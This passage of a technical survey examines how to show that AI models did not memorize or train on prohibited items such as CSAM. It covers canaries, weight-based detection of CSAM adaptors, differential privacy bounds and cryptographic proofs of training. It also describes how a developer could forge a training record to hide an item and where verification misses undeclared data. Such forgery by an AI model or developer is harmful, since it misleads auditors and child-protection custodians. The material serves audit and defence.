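All the canaries below the second row also had hidden codes. When the code was visible, the model learned to copy it from the question, which did not require associating it with the customer. Repeating a stand-in is therefore of little use as a test unless predicting it poses the same problem as predicting the prohibited item. For an image generator, the stand-ins would need captions like those of the prohibited images, and the developer does not know those captions.

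Canaries inserted late in training were the most exposed when the learning rate stayed constant, but the least exposed when it fell toward zero. A developer doesn't know when an unidentified item appeared in training, so it should spread its canaries over the whole run and use the highest exposure it measures.

The last two rows show that canaries also affect one another. In an image-and-text model, adding more frequently repeated canaries raised the median exposure of canaries that appeared once from 4.11 to 6.99. This complicates measuring very low rates, because showing that q₁ is no higher than 10⁻⁵ takes about 300,000 single-copy items, and adding that many canaries could change the memorization the developer is trying to measure. Related prohibited items might also affect one another, in which case isolated canaries would be poor substitutes for them.

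Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that low extraction risk under one protocol is not enough evidence of low risk under another, and that their results do not establish how high the risk is for natural private records. They recommend varying the context, the timing and the mix of canaries to see whether the conclusion changes. The highest extraction rate across those variations gives a certifier a more cautious estimate than the average, but it is not a proven upper limit.

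Only tests on real items can show whether the rates measured on proxies also apply to those items. Mai and colleagues call for research on which proxies support valid conclusions, because a model may represent the real material differently. They propose that organizations authorized under Britain's testing defense repeat proxy experiments on the real material.

Image generators trained on LAION-5B before its cleanup could be a starting point. Custodians know which links in the dataset matched their lists. If an image was still available when a developer downloaded the data, a custodian could compare its score with the scores of harmless images with the same duplicate count. This would test the inequality directly for known items without training a new model on CSAM, though the inequality might still fail for unlisted items.

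### Assessment without output

Some researchers have developed tests for signs that someone has adapted a model to a whole category of material. These tests need neither a specific item nor a generated image. Most of this work concerns LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adaptors, small files that customize an image generator. An adaptor leaves the original weights W unchanged and adds a correction ΔW = BA, where B and A are small matrices. Offenders use adaptors to specialize public models for CSAM, and platforms that host adaptors need to screen them without generating anything.

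Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, introduced a method called Gaussian probing. The tester feeds random noise into the model with the adaptor attached, gives it no prompt, and runs the noise-removal steps. At each step, the program records the activations, the numbers that the model calculates internally, at selected layers. It never converts the result into a picture. It averages the activations over the T steps and over m different noise inputs:

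Φ = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/T) Σₜ Hₜ(νⱼ),

where Hₜ(νⱼ) stands for the activations at step t for noise input νⱼ. A simple classifier then learns to distinguish the averages of harmful adaptors from those of harmless ones.

The researchers tested the method on three image generators, using about 1,000 adaptors from a public platform and others specialized for CSAM. Some of the public adaptors were trained on adult sexual content and some on other harmless material. Authorized organizations held the CSAM adaptors throughout, and the researchers never possessed them or the underlying images. The classifier identified every CSAM adaptor in the test data. The last column gives the lowest true detection rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence, assuming the adaptors are independent and representative.

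| Image generator | CSAM adaptors tested | Detected | Lower limit on power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | 85% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 34 | 92% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 96% |

For the first two generators, the classifier wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the adaptors without sexual content. For FLUX.1-dev, it flagged 4.21% of the adaptors without sexual content and 1.90% of the adult adaptors. Some of the flagged adult adaptors may have been trained on CSAM. Suriyakumar and colleagues caution that the results show the groups are separable in the available data, not that detection would be nearly perfect in practice.

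Another method doesn't run the model at all. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, analyze the correction ΔW directly. In a simplified adaptor that has learned one subject,

ΔW = γ · w · aᵀ,

where a responds to a cue in the input, w is the direction that the adaptor adds to the layer's output, and γ is the strength. A standard matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition, recovers w. The researchers combine these directions across layers and train a classifier on them.

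Africa and colleagues tested the classifier without CSAM, using the age of the people in synthetic face pictures as a proxy. It distinguished adaptors trained on pictures of children, youths and adults with an average AUC of 0.993, compared with 0.967 for Gaussian probing. On a broader set of 957 adaptors covering seven subjects, Gaussian probing scored slightly higher than the classifier, 0.986 to 0.976, and combining the two methods raised the score to at least 0.993. The researchers state that success with age does not guarantee that the method would detect adaptors that combine children with sexual content.

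### Specialization is not memorization of one item

Both methods detect what an adaptor mainly learned. An adaptor can be specialized for CSAM without having memorized any particular photograph, and even a general-purpose model can memorize one. Mai and colleagues also note that classifying an adaptor's subject is weaker than showing that images can be recovered from the adaptor.

Africa and colleagues also tested much larger shares of target images than the share of known CSAM found in LAION-5B. They mixed face pictures into the training data of otherwise unrelated adaptors. When faces made up 5% to 10% of the data, the method separated these adaptors from ones trained without faces with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.88. In LAION-5B, about one link in 2.6 million matched a CSAM hash list. Five percent is about 130,000 times that share, so the experiment gives no reason to expect the method to detect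 such a small amount, let alone a single photograph.

A clean result can therefore support the narrow claim that an adaptor shows no sign of specialization in a category on which the classifier has been validated. It does not support a claim of non-memorization. It also doesn't rule out the ability to produce the material, because the original model may already have that ability, or a user may combine several adaptors that each look harmless.

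Kale and colleagues list as an open problem how to assess automatically whether a model can generate CSAM and whether its training data contained CSAM. They call for ways to extract training data without directly prompting the model. They also note that no one has explored auditing for CSAM capabilities with mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a model's internal components work. Mai and colleagues add the problems of extending non-generative tests beyond adaptors, making them robust to deliberate evasion, and detecting whether a model specializes in a particular person.

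Pretrained models matter most for accidental memorization and are especially hard to test. With an adaptor, the tester has the original model and the exact change that fine-tuning made, but a pretrained model has no comparable earlier version because its training started from random weights, and everything it learned is mixed together. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether their approach can work on pretrained models, citing the models' scale and the shortage of labeled examples. Training a classifier would require many pretrained models known to have trained on prohibited items and many known not to have. Someone would have to certify that the training data for the second group was clean.

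## What does differential privacy guarantee about a rare item?

A developer can train a model with *differential privacy*, a property of the training procedure that limits how much any one training example can change the result. The limit applies to every example, so the developer does not have to know which examples are prohibited, or whether any are. No test of a finished model covers unidentified items in this way.

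### The definition

A model's weights start at random values and training uses the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. We can therefore ask how likely training is to produce a model with a given property, such as the ability to complete a particular passage.

A training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and every set A of possible models,

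Pr[M(D) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ A] + δ.

For a certifier, D contains the prohibited item, D′ does not, and A is the set of models to rule out. If ε and δ were both zero, the item would make no difference. With ε = 2, an outcome can be up to e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely with the item as without it. δ is an allowance for rare outcomes that exceed this ratio, so developers set it very low.

The guarantee also covers anything people later do with the model, as long as they do not go back to the training data. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) calls this immunity to post-processing. Prompting, jailbreaking and studying the published weights are all post-processing, so the guarantee, unlike a limit on the number of queries, still holds after the weights are openly released.

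### Clipping and noise

The usual way to achieve differential privacy is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), from *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). For each example in a batch, ordinary training calculates a *gradient*, the change to the weights that would most quickly improve the model's prediction of that example. It then adjusts the weights using the average gradient. An unusual example can have a very long gradient and so influence the model heavily.

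DP-SGD changes each training step as follows:

1. The program draws the batch at random, giving every example the same small chance of inclusion.
2. It *clips* the gradients, shortening any that are longer than a fixed length C to exactly C.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise, with a standard deviation of σC, to every coordinate of the sum.
4. It divides the result by the batch size B and updates the weights.

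For gradients gᵢ, the update uses

(1/B) · [Σ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C) + noise].

Clipping limits what one example can contribute, and the noise hides a contribution of that size. The random draw also helps because an attacker does not know which steps used the example. A program called a privacy accountant then combines the effects of all the steps and calculates ε for a chosen δ.

One example is VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters that Google released in September 2025. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma*, training took 100,000 steps with an average of 517,989 sequences per batch and σ of about 0.61. Each sequence had 1,024 tokens, so the 13 trillion tokens of training data make about 12.7 billion sequences. Each sequence had a chance of about one in 24,500 of being in any given batch, and training used a typical sequence about four times. The resulting guarantee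 for each sequence, which accounts for this repeated use, is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

### What the guarantee implies for tests and copies

Let A be the set of models for which a membership test flags the item. The probability of A is the test's power if the item was in the data, and its false-positive rate if it was not. The definition then gives

power ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

At ε = 2, no membership test can have more than 7.4% power at a false-positive rate of 1%, or more than 0.74% at a rate of 0.1%. A positive result can multiply the odds of membership by at most about 7.4, which would raise a 10% chance to 45%.

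A certifier loses little by giving up on membership tests here. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Debugging Differential Privacy* that if nobody can tell whether an example was in the training data, nobody can extract it.

The definition also limits extraction directly. Let p₀ be the chance that a stated procedure reproduces the item from a model trained without it. If the item was in the data, the chance is

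p ≤ e^ε · p₀ + δ.

Suppose p₀ is 10⁻¹⁵, which is realistic for a distinctive 50-token passage. With VaultGemma's figures, the first term is 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ and the second is 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The second is about 15,000 times as large, so for a rare item the limit is effectively δ, or about one in nine billion.

The procedure can include any number of prompts and can count near-copies as successes. A million attempts would raise p₀ to about 10⁻⁹ and the limit to about 7.5 × 10⁻⁹, but would not multiply δ. If a prompt contains the item itself, the limit is too high to be useful, because any model can copy its prompt and p₀ is therefore close to 1.

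These probabilities cover the randomness of both training and sampling, but a certifier has one particular model. To deal with this, let A instead be the set of models that generate the item with a probability above, say, one in a million. If training without the item would practically never produce such a model, then training with it produces one with a probability of at most about δ.

Differential privacy proves that any distinctive item occupying one training sequence has at most about a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of being extractable. If 380 such prohibited items had slipped past the filters, the chance that any of them was extractable would be at most about 4 × 10⁻⁸. This guarantee is much stronger than the evidence from testing ordinary models, where even a limit of 10⁻⁵ would require testing about 300,000 single-copy items and extracting none.

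Multiplying δ by the 12.7 billion sequences in the dataset gives 1.4, so the stated limit would allow a procedure that published one training sequence at random. DP-SGD does nothing like this, and the same training run also satisfies smaller values of δ with larger values of ε. Still, a certifier should choose δ according to the number of items that could do harm.

Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022) found in *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* that most examples have stronger protection than the stated worst-case limit. Examples that the model predicts poorly have weaker protection than the rest. A prohibited item that looks unlike the other data may well be one of these, so a certificate should rely on the worst-case limit.

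### What VaultGemma gave up

Google tested VaultGemma on about a million training passages and detected no memorization, even when counting continuations that differed from the original by up to 10%. Earlier Gemma models all had detectable rates of memorization. VaultGemma used an older training recipe from Gemma 2, so the privacy method likely caused the improvement.

Training with differential privacy made the model less capable. The table compares its scores with those of a model of the same size trained without differential privacy and those of OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019.

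| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easier school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google's announcement, also titled *VaultGemma*, describes the model as about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The largest loss in the table is on general knowledge. We would expect this from Feldman's argument about rare examples, since a model that cannot retain single examples cannot retain facts that appear only once.

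Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, examined this loss more closely by having models write articles on 231 scientific topics and automatically checking what share of the claims the corresponding Wikipedia articles supported. VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained on the same mixture of data. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although its training ended before any of those articles existed. VaultGemma filled the gaps in what it had learned with false statements, rather than just leaving out the missing facts.

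### Several copies of one item

Under VaultGemma's guarantee, each copy of a sequence counts as a separate example. Google sampled more heavily from better sources for the training mixture, so some documents could appear in it up to seven times, though for most sources the figure was below three. An item that appeared only once on the web could therefore have seven copies in the training data.

To get a limit for several copies, we can apply the definition once for each copy. Removing the first of two copies gives p ≤ e^ε · p₁ + δ, where p₁ is the chance with one copy left. Removing the second gives p₁ ≤ e^ε · p₀ + δ. Together,

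p ≤ e^(2ε) · p₀ + (1 + e^ε) · δ.

For k copies, ε becomes kε and δ becomes

δₖ = δ · (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) = δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

This is *group privacy*. It applies to any k examples, so altered copies and quotations count in the same way as identical ones. Starting from VaultGemma's figures, the rule gives:

| Copies | ε | δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2 | 4 | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
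| 5 | 10 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 7 | 14 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | 20 | 0.0084 |
| 12 | 24 | 0.46 |
| 13 | 26 | 3.4 |

If the training data contains seven copies of a rare item, the probability that the model reproduces it is at most about one in 48,000. With 13 copies, δ is above 1, so the limit is meaningless because no probability can exceed 1.

The rule is pessimistic because it works for any procedure and ignores how DP-SGD operates. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) explains that such conversions can combine worst cases that no single pair of datasets produces together. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (Ganesh, 2024) gives a tighter method that considers all the copies at once. At each step, the number of copies in the batch follows a binomial distribution and is usually zero, occasionally one and very rarely more. The noise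 has to hide only the copies in the batch. The accountant calculates the privacy loss from this distribution and combines it over the whole run.

Ganesh compared the methods for a typical small image model trained for 2,000 steps. With δ fixed at 10⁻⁶, the tight value of ε grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, even when it reached about 50. The value from the generic conversion grew exponentially, and at one noise level the standard software returned an infinite ε for nine or more copies.

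If VaultGemma's ε also grew in proportion to the number of copies, 13 copies would give ε = 26 with δ still at 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. For a long passage with a p₀ of 10⁻²¹, the chance of reproduction would then be at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, whereas the generic rule gives no limit. The guarantee would stop limiting that chance at about 25 copies. A rough hand estimate from VaultGemma's noise, batch size and number of steps is even more favorable, with an ε of about 7 for seven copies at a δ near 10⁻¹⁰. A certifier should use accounting software to calculate the exact figures, which requires no further training of the model.

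No accounting method can give a useful guarantee for an item with hundreds of copies. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested VaultGemma on 14,460 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, giving it 50 tokens of each. VaultGemma reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 7.6% of the passages, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B. With five random attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%.

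Diwan and colleagues used no matched controls, so some of these passages may have been predictable. They also could not tell how often each passage appeared in VaultGemma's own data. But in one example the model completed the second half of a SHA-1 hash, which nobody could guess from the first half. The result is consistent with Google's guarantee, which is weak for text that appears often, and with Google's clean test, which sampled passages that mostly appear once.

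Differential privacy and deduplication therefore work well together. Deduplication handles heavily repeated items, for which the privacy guarantee is too weak to be useful, and group privacy covers a few near-duplicates that deduplication misses. The developer still has to argue that no prohibited item has more than a stated number of copies left in the training data.

### What counts as one example

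A guarantee for one sequence does not cover a whole document that spans several. Google cut long documents into pieces of 1,024 tokens, so a classified report of 10,000 tokens would span at least ten sequences, or at least 70 if the report entered the mixture seven times. A short passage that appears only once in the report is better protected, since it normally falls within one sequence per copy, or two if a cut runs through it, whereas a name that recurs on every page may be in all 70.

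For photographs, the natural unit to protect is one picture with its caption. This would protect a single picture of a child, but a series of 200 pictures of the same child would count as 200 units, so the model could learn the child's appearance from the series without memorizing any one picture. Google's announcement recommends making each user the unit where the data has a clear link to users, but scraped photographs of unidentified victims have no labels that provide such a link.

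A developer could choose larger units, such as everything from one website or every cluster of similar images. *JAX-Privacy* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) describes the library that Google used for VaultGemma. The library can clip the combined gradient of a group as well as that of a single example. Larger units need more noise or more data for the same guarantee. Copies the developer puts in different groups still count separately.

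The guarantee also does not cover anything the developer did outside private training. VaultGemma uses a tokenizer that Google built without differential privacy for an earlier Gemma model. The gap is probably small because a tokenizer stores only short pieces of text, but a complete certificate would have to cover it.

Later fine-tuning leaves a larger gap, because the new data has no protection unless the developer trains on it privately too. This is why VaultGemma could memorize the email addresses and phone numbers that Noor and colleagues planted in its fine-tuning data. Further training on other data cannot weaken the guarantee for the original data, since it is post-processing.

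The reverse arrangement, ordinary pretraining followed by private fine-tuning, is more common for large models but protects only the fine-tuning data. It does not erase what the model memorized during pretraining. Google's report warns that the label "private" can create a false sense of security in this case. Ramesh and colleagues tested how well a 6-billion-parameter model wrote about topics from its original training data, and found no significant difference after private fine-tuning and after ordinary fine-tuning.

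### Facts from many sources

Differential privacy allows a model to learn whatever many examples have in common, because removing any one of them would change little. Google says VaultGemma "essentially does not know" a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally provide one that occurs in many. If newspapers have reported the contents of a classified document, the model may learn the secret from the articles even though the guarantee for the document itself still holds. For the same reason, the guarantee does not limit a model's ability to generate new CSAM by combining concepts from many harmless pictures.

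The number of repetitions a model needs to learn a fact is hard to predict from ε. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, that appeared between 1 and 60 times in each of 15 passes over the data. Without differential privacy, a pretrained GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass (900 times in total).

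VaultGemma has a lower ε but still learned many repeated passages. The two results are compatible because learning depends on the amount of noise relative to the batch size. A huge dataset lets a developer use huge batches, which average out the noise, and ε stays low because each example appears in few batches. A certifier should therefore not infer from a small ε that a model failed to learn a fact that appeared in dozens of documents.

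### Errors in the implementation

The guarantee holds only if the code does what the proof assumes. McKenna and colleagues warn that mistakes tend to go unnoticed, because a program that adds too little noise trains smoothly and produces a more accurate model.

An audit can expose such mistakes by running a membership test. If the test's power exceeds the limit of e^ε × false-positive rate + δ, the claimed values are wrong. Tramèr and colleagues audited a training method whose developers claimed ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for a model that recognizes handwritten digits. They trained 100,000 models on the standard dataset and another 100,000 on the same data plus one mislabeled image. They flagged the image as a member whenever a model's loss on it was below 2.64.

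The test flagged 4,922 of the models that had trained on the image and 174 of those that had not, a ratio of about 28. The claimed ε of 0.21 allows a ratio of about 1.23. After allowing for chance, the researchers concluded with near certainty that ε was above 2.79. The program had divided by the batch size one time too many, which made the noise thousands of times too small. About 1,000 models would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence.

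Cebere and colleagues checked the programs' internal steps instead. Their tool records a run on one dataset, replays it with the same random numbers on a dataset that differs by one record, and checks whether anything changes by more than the code allows for. They examined 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations, though they stopped checking each program at its first error. Some violations were serious, such as a formula that could reduce the noise to zero. The one in Opacus, a popular library for DP-SGD, revealed the size of the dataset, a leak that matters mainly when the dataset is small. They found none in JAX-Privacy.

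Another common error is to calculate ε for one method of forming batches and train with another. The usual proof assumes Poisson sampling, in which each example enters each batch independently. Most training software instead shuffles the data and takes batches in order. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) reports that most implementations shuffle but publish the ε for Poisson sampling. Shuffling can give weaker protection, so the published ε is not valid. Google avoided this error by using a form of Poisson sampling that pads or trims batches to a fixed size and adjusting its privacy accounting to match.

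An audit gives only a lower limit on the true ε, and a better attack might give a higher one, so passing an audit does not prove that the guarantee holds. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) describes tests of a program that added too little noise for its claimed ε of 1.27. The standard method did not detect the violation even when the true ε was as high as 2.17. A method that modeled the full trade-off between false positives and missed cases detected an error that the standard method had missed.

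Audits cannot confirm a very small δ. Checking that an event is no more common than a claimed probability of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ would take about 27 billion training runs. For a rare prohibited item, where δ sets the limit, the certificate therefore depends on the proof, a careful review of the code, and evidence that the developer ran that code on all the data.

### Why private models are small

The noise is a bigger problem for larger models. In VaultGemma's average gradient, the noise in each coordinate was about a millionth of the clipping length C, but over a billion coordinates this adds up to a vector of length 0.04C. With 100 times as many parameters and the same settings, the length would be 0.4C. By comparison, the average of the clipped gradients can never be longer than C and is usually much shorter.

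McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, measured how training privately changes the best use of computing power. They trained models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels and fitted curves to predict a model's loss. For the same computation, the best private model was typically at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one and needed much larger batches. Well-chosen settings used 5 to 100 times less computation than baseline settings. VaultGemma's final loss was within 1% of the prediction.

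The study also found that extra computation sometimes barely helps unless the developer has more data or accepts a higher ε. Larger batches reduce the effect of the noise, but with a fixed dataset they also use each example more often, so more noise is needed to keep the same ε.

Ertan and van Dijk prove that, for one shuffled pass over the data in M steps, some attack does substantially better than guessing unless the noise level σ is at least 1/√(2 ln M). With 100,000 steps, this threshold is about 0.21. Below it, an attacker who sees every update could correctly detect a training example about 73% of the time, with a false-positive rate of 27%. Longer training hardly lowers the threshold. VaultGemma's σ of 0.61 is well above it.

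Speed is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. *FlashDP* (2025) reports private training of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model at about 90% of the ordinary speed, but this was a test of efficiency and did not produce a private model of that size for others to use. *JAX-Privacy* reports that Google has privately fine-tuned models with several billion parameters, but the model it names as privately pretrained is VaultGemma. No larger privately pretrained language model appears to have followed, and Ramesh and colleagues still used VaultGemma as their example in 2026. A developer of a much larger model has no established method to follow yet, and would have to expect a considerable loss of ability.

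### Near access-freeness

A guarantee designed for copyright avoids most of this loss by limiting what a model outputs instead of how it learns. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) compares the model p with a "safe" model that never had access to the work in question. The model is *k-near access-free* on a prompt x if its outputs stay within a distance k of the safe model's outputs. With the strictest measure of distance, and k in bits, this means

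p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe(y | x)

for every output y. If k is 1, the model is at most twice as likely to produce a copy as a model that never saw the original.

A developer can build such a model without adding noise. The developer splits the data into two halves with no work in both, trains one model on each half, and gives every output a probability proportional to the lower of the two models' probabilities. A passage that one model memorized remains improbable because the other model never trained on it. The value of k depends on how much the two models agree. If their output distributions overlap by half, k is 1.

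This method is less suitable for prohibited items, because the developer has to put every copy of an item in the same half and cannot do so reliably for items it has not identified. One near-duplicate in the other half may be enough for both models to memorize the item, which can remove the guarantee entirely. With differential privacy, by contrast, a second copy weakens the guarantee by a known amount.

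The near access-free limit also applies to only one prompt at a time. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a near access-free model can still enable verbatim copying, and notes that the definition gives no guarantee against a user who combines many prompts. Differential privacy limits the combined result of all prompts.

Finally, the protection comes from how the system combines the two models. Either model may have memorized the item, and anyone who obtains both sets of weights can query each model separately. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) has the same limitation. It leaves an existing model unchanged and blends its next-token probabilities with those of a safe model, keeping the total divergence within a chosen budget. Either method could support a claim about a hosted service, but not about published weights. Anchored decoding also needs a safe model that never trained on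 the prohibited items, so a developer using it would first have to show that the safe model's training data contained none of them.

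## Can the training record prove that an item was left out?

Differential privacy limits what a model can retain of an item it trained on. A developer with a complete record of the training could try to prove something stronger, that the item was never in the data. An ideal proof would have three steps:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the dataset, so that nobody can change the contents later without detection.
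2. The developer proves that no entry matches a custodian's hash list.
3. The developer proves that the weights came from that dataset alone.

The first two steps use well-established cryptography. The third is much harder because training a large model takes far more computation than a verifier can feasibly repeat.

### Commitments and hash trees

A *commitment* is a short value that binds its publisher to particular data without revealing the data. For a large dataset, the usual commitment is the root of a hash tree, also known as a Merkle tree. Suppose the dataset has four documents, A, B, C and D, and H is an exact hash function. The developer calculates

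h₁ = H(H(A), H(B)), h₂ = H(H(C), H(D)), root = H(h₁, h₂)

and publishes the root. Changing one letter of any document would change the root. To prove later that C is in the dataset, the developer reveals C, H(D) and h₁, and anyone can recompute the root from them. These proofs stay short even for huge datasets. For VaultGemma's 12.7 billion sequences, each would need only 34 hashes.

To prove that an item is absent, the developer puts the leaves of the tree in numerical order. Suppose the four hashes are 12, 27, 41 and 58, and the custodian asks about 35. The developer reveals 27 and 41 and proves that they are the second and third leaves. In a sorted tree, 35 would have to lie between them, so it is absent. The proof fails if the tree is not sorted, because a dishonest developer could have put 35 after 58. So either the verifier has to check the order of all the leaves, or the developer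 has to prove it.

The custodian has to disclose the hashes it asks about, but may not want to. *Private set intersection* lets two parties find the entries their lists share without showing each other the rest. In one version, each party raises its hashes to a secret power and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a prime number. In this example, the prime is 23, the developer's secret power is 3, and the custodian's is 5.

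| Owner | Hash | After the owner's power | After both powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Developer | 5 | 10 | 19 |
| Custodian | 5 | 20 | 19 |
| Custodian | 7 | 17 | 14 |

The parties exchange the numbers in the third column, and each raises the numbers it receives to its own power. The order of the powers does not matter, so the shared hash becomes 19 on both sides, while the other two hashes have no match. With a prime hundreds of digits long, neither party can recover the other's hashes.

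The result is reliable only if both parties enter their full lists. A developer who knew about a prohibited item could leave out its hash, so the developer also has to prove that the hashes it entered are the leaves of the tree it committed to.

### Checking a training transcript

A verifier could check the third step by repeating the whole training run, but this would take as much compute as the original. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) looked for a check that takes less compute, which they call proof of training data.

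The developer gives the verifier a transcript containing the training data in the order used, the code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. The developer has to trust the verifier with all of this, although in principle it could hand over only hashes and supply the data on a secure computer cluster.

The verifier first recalculates the random seed that set the starting weights and the order of the data. The developer must derive this seed from the hashes of all the training items, so changing even one item would produce a completely different order. This prevents the developer from designing a false dataset to fit the finished weights.

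The verifier then tests whether each checkpoint fits the data listed before it. A model briefly overfits to what it has just seen, so the score

memorization = average loss on unseen text − loss on the item

tends to peak at the checkpoint immediately after the item. Scoring 1% of the data in this way costs about 1.3% as much as the original training. Finally, the verifier retrains any suspicious segments and compares the resulting weights with the recorded ones.

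Choi and colleagues tested the checks mainly on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens.

| False record | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Two training runs spliced together | The weights jump at the splice, and later checkpoints show no memory of earlier data |
| Invented checkpoints between two real ones | The checkpoints show no sign of training on the data listed just before them |
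| Listed data that the developer did not use | Too many listed items score like unseen text, even when only 5% are missing |
| Undeclared data added to one segment | The weights move unusually far |

The last check matters most for prohibited items, and it is the weakest. The verifier cannot score undeclared items because it does not know what they are, so it must rely on how far the weights moved. In the experiments, this distance revealed an addition of 50% when the extra data was text of the same kind, and 5% when it was computer code. Each segment had about 490 million tokens, so 5% is about 25 million tokens. A classified report of 10,000 tokens would be 0.002% of a segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that an efficient verifier is nearly certain to miss a few extra items, and that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations.

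### Forged records

A developer who discovers a prohibited item after training might rewrite the record to hide it. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) shows how to attempt this. The researchers replaced every training batch that contained a chosen image with another batch that moved the weights in almost the same way, producing a plausible record of training without the image. They produced such records for at least 98.8% of the images in a set of handwritten digits and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10. The method failed for images unlike the rest of the data, and many prohibited images may be of this kind.

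A verifier can detect most of these forgeries by recomputing the steps precisely enough. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared forgery errors with the small numerical differences that arise when someone honestly repeats a step, and found that the forgery errors were often several orders of magnitude larger. They came closest to the honest differences when the researchers replaced one example in a batch of 100 and trained with bfloat16, a low-precision number format. This is also the realistic case for a single prohibited item. Recomputing steps on the same type of chip with deterministic settings eliminated the honest differences, so a verifier with that equipment could reject any deviation.

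Publishing the commitment before training gives better protection. A forger needs to know the weights at a given step to choose a substitute batch for it, and by then the published root already includes the original batch.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone convince a verifier that they carried out a stated calculation correctly, without revealing the private inputs. A complete proof of training would show that every update used the committed data and the declared procedure. It would therefore rule out even a small effect on the weights from an undeclared item.

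The difficulty is the amount of computation and memory needed to produce the proof. These proofs usually require exact arithmetic on whole numbers, but chips train models with low-precision arithmetic that involves rounding. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one step of LoRA fine-tuning for a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The work fits on a single chip only because the software handles one layer at a time. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, compare earlier proofs of training with their own system, which proves a score of the finished model instead.

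| System | What the proof covers | Largest model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One full training step | 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | One step of LoRA fine-tuning | 13 billion parameters | About 4 minutes |
| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's score on 512 tokens | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds |

At Kaizen's speed, proving 100,000 training steps one after another would take 2.8 years for a model about a hundredth the size of VaultGemma. VeriLoRA handles much larger models because fine-tuning changes only a small adaptor. However, each proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself and does not cover the data used to train the original model.

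zkLLMPoT avoids the cost of proving each step by leaving the training data out of the proof. The developer commits to the weights, an auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves what loss the committed model has on it. (The 131 seconds is a total from benchmarks of the main operations, not a complete run.) Liang and colleagues suggest using a low loss on one chosen passage as a sign of memorization. A custodian could not use this for prohibited text, however, because the auditor has to send the passage to the developer.

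A proof that covers only a sample of the training would take much less computation. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes one for models of about 405 billion parameters. The developer would commit to the dataset and starting weights, publish hashes of intermediate results during training, and prove that whichever calculations an auditor picked were done correctly. Monitors on the network between the machines would provide independent evidence that the training took place.

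They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training and that a working prototype is about three years away. Nobody has built it, and the design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The design also checks claims about the data by running a public classifier on sampled entries. This can show that flagged content is below some share of the dataset, but the sample would almost certainly miss an item that occurs once in billions of entries.

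### Attested hardware and signed records

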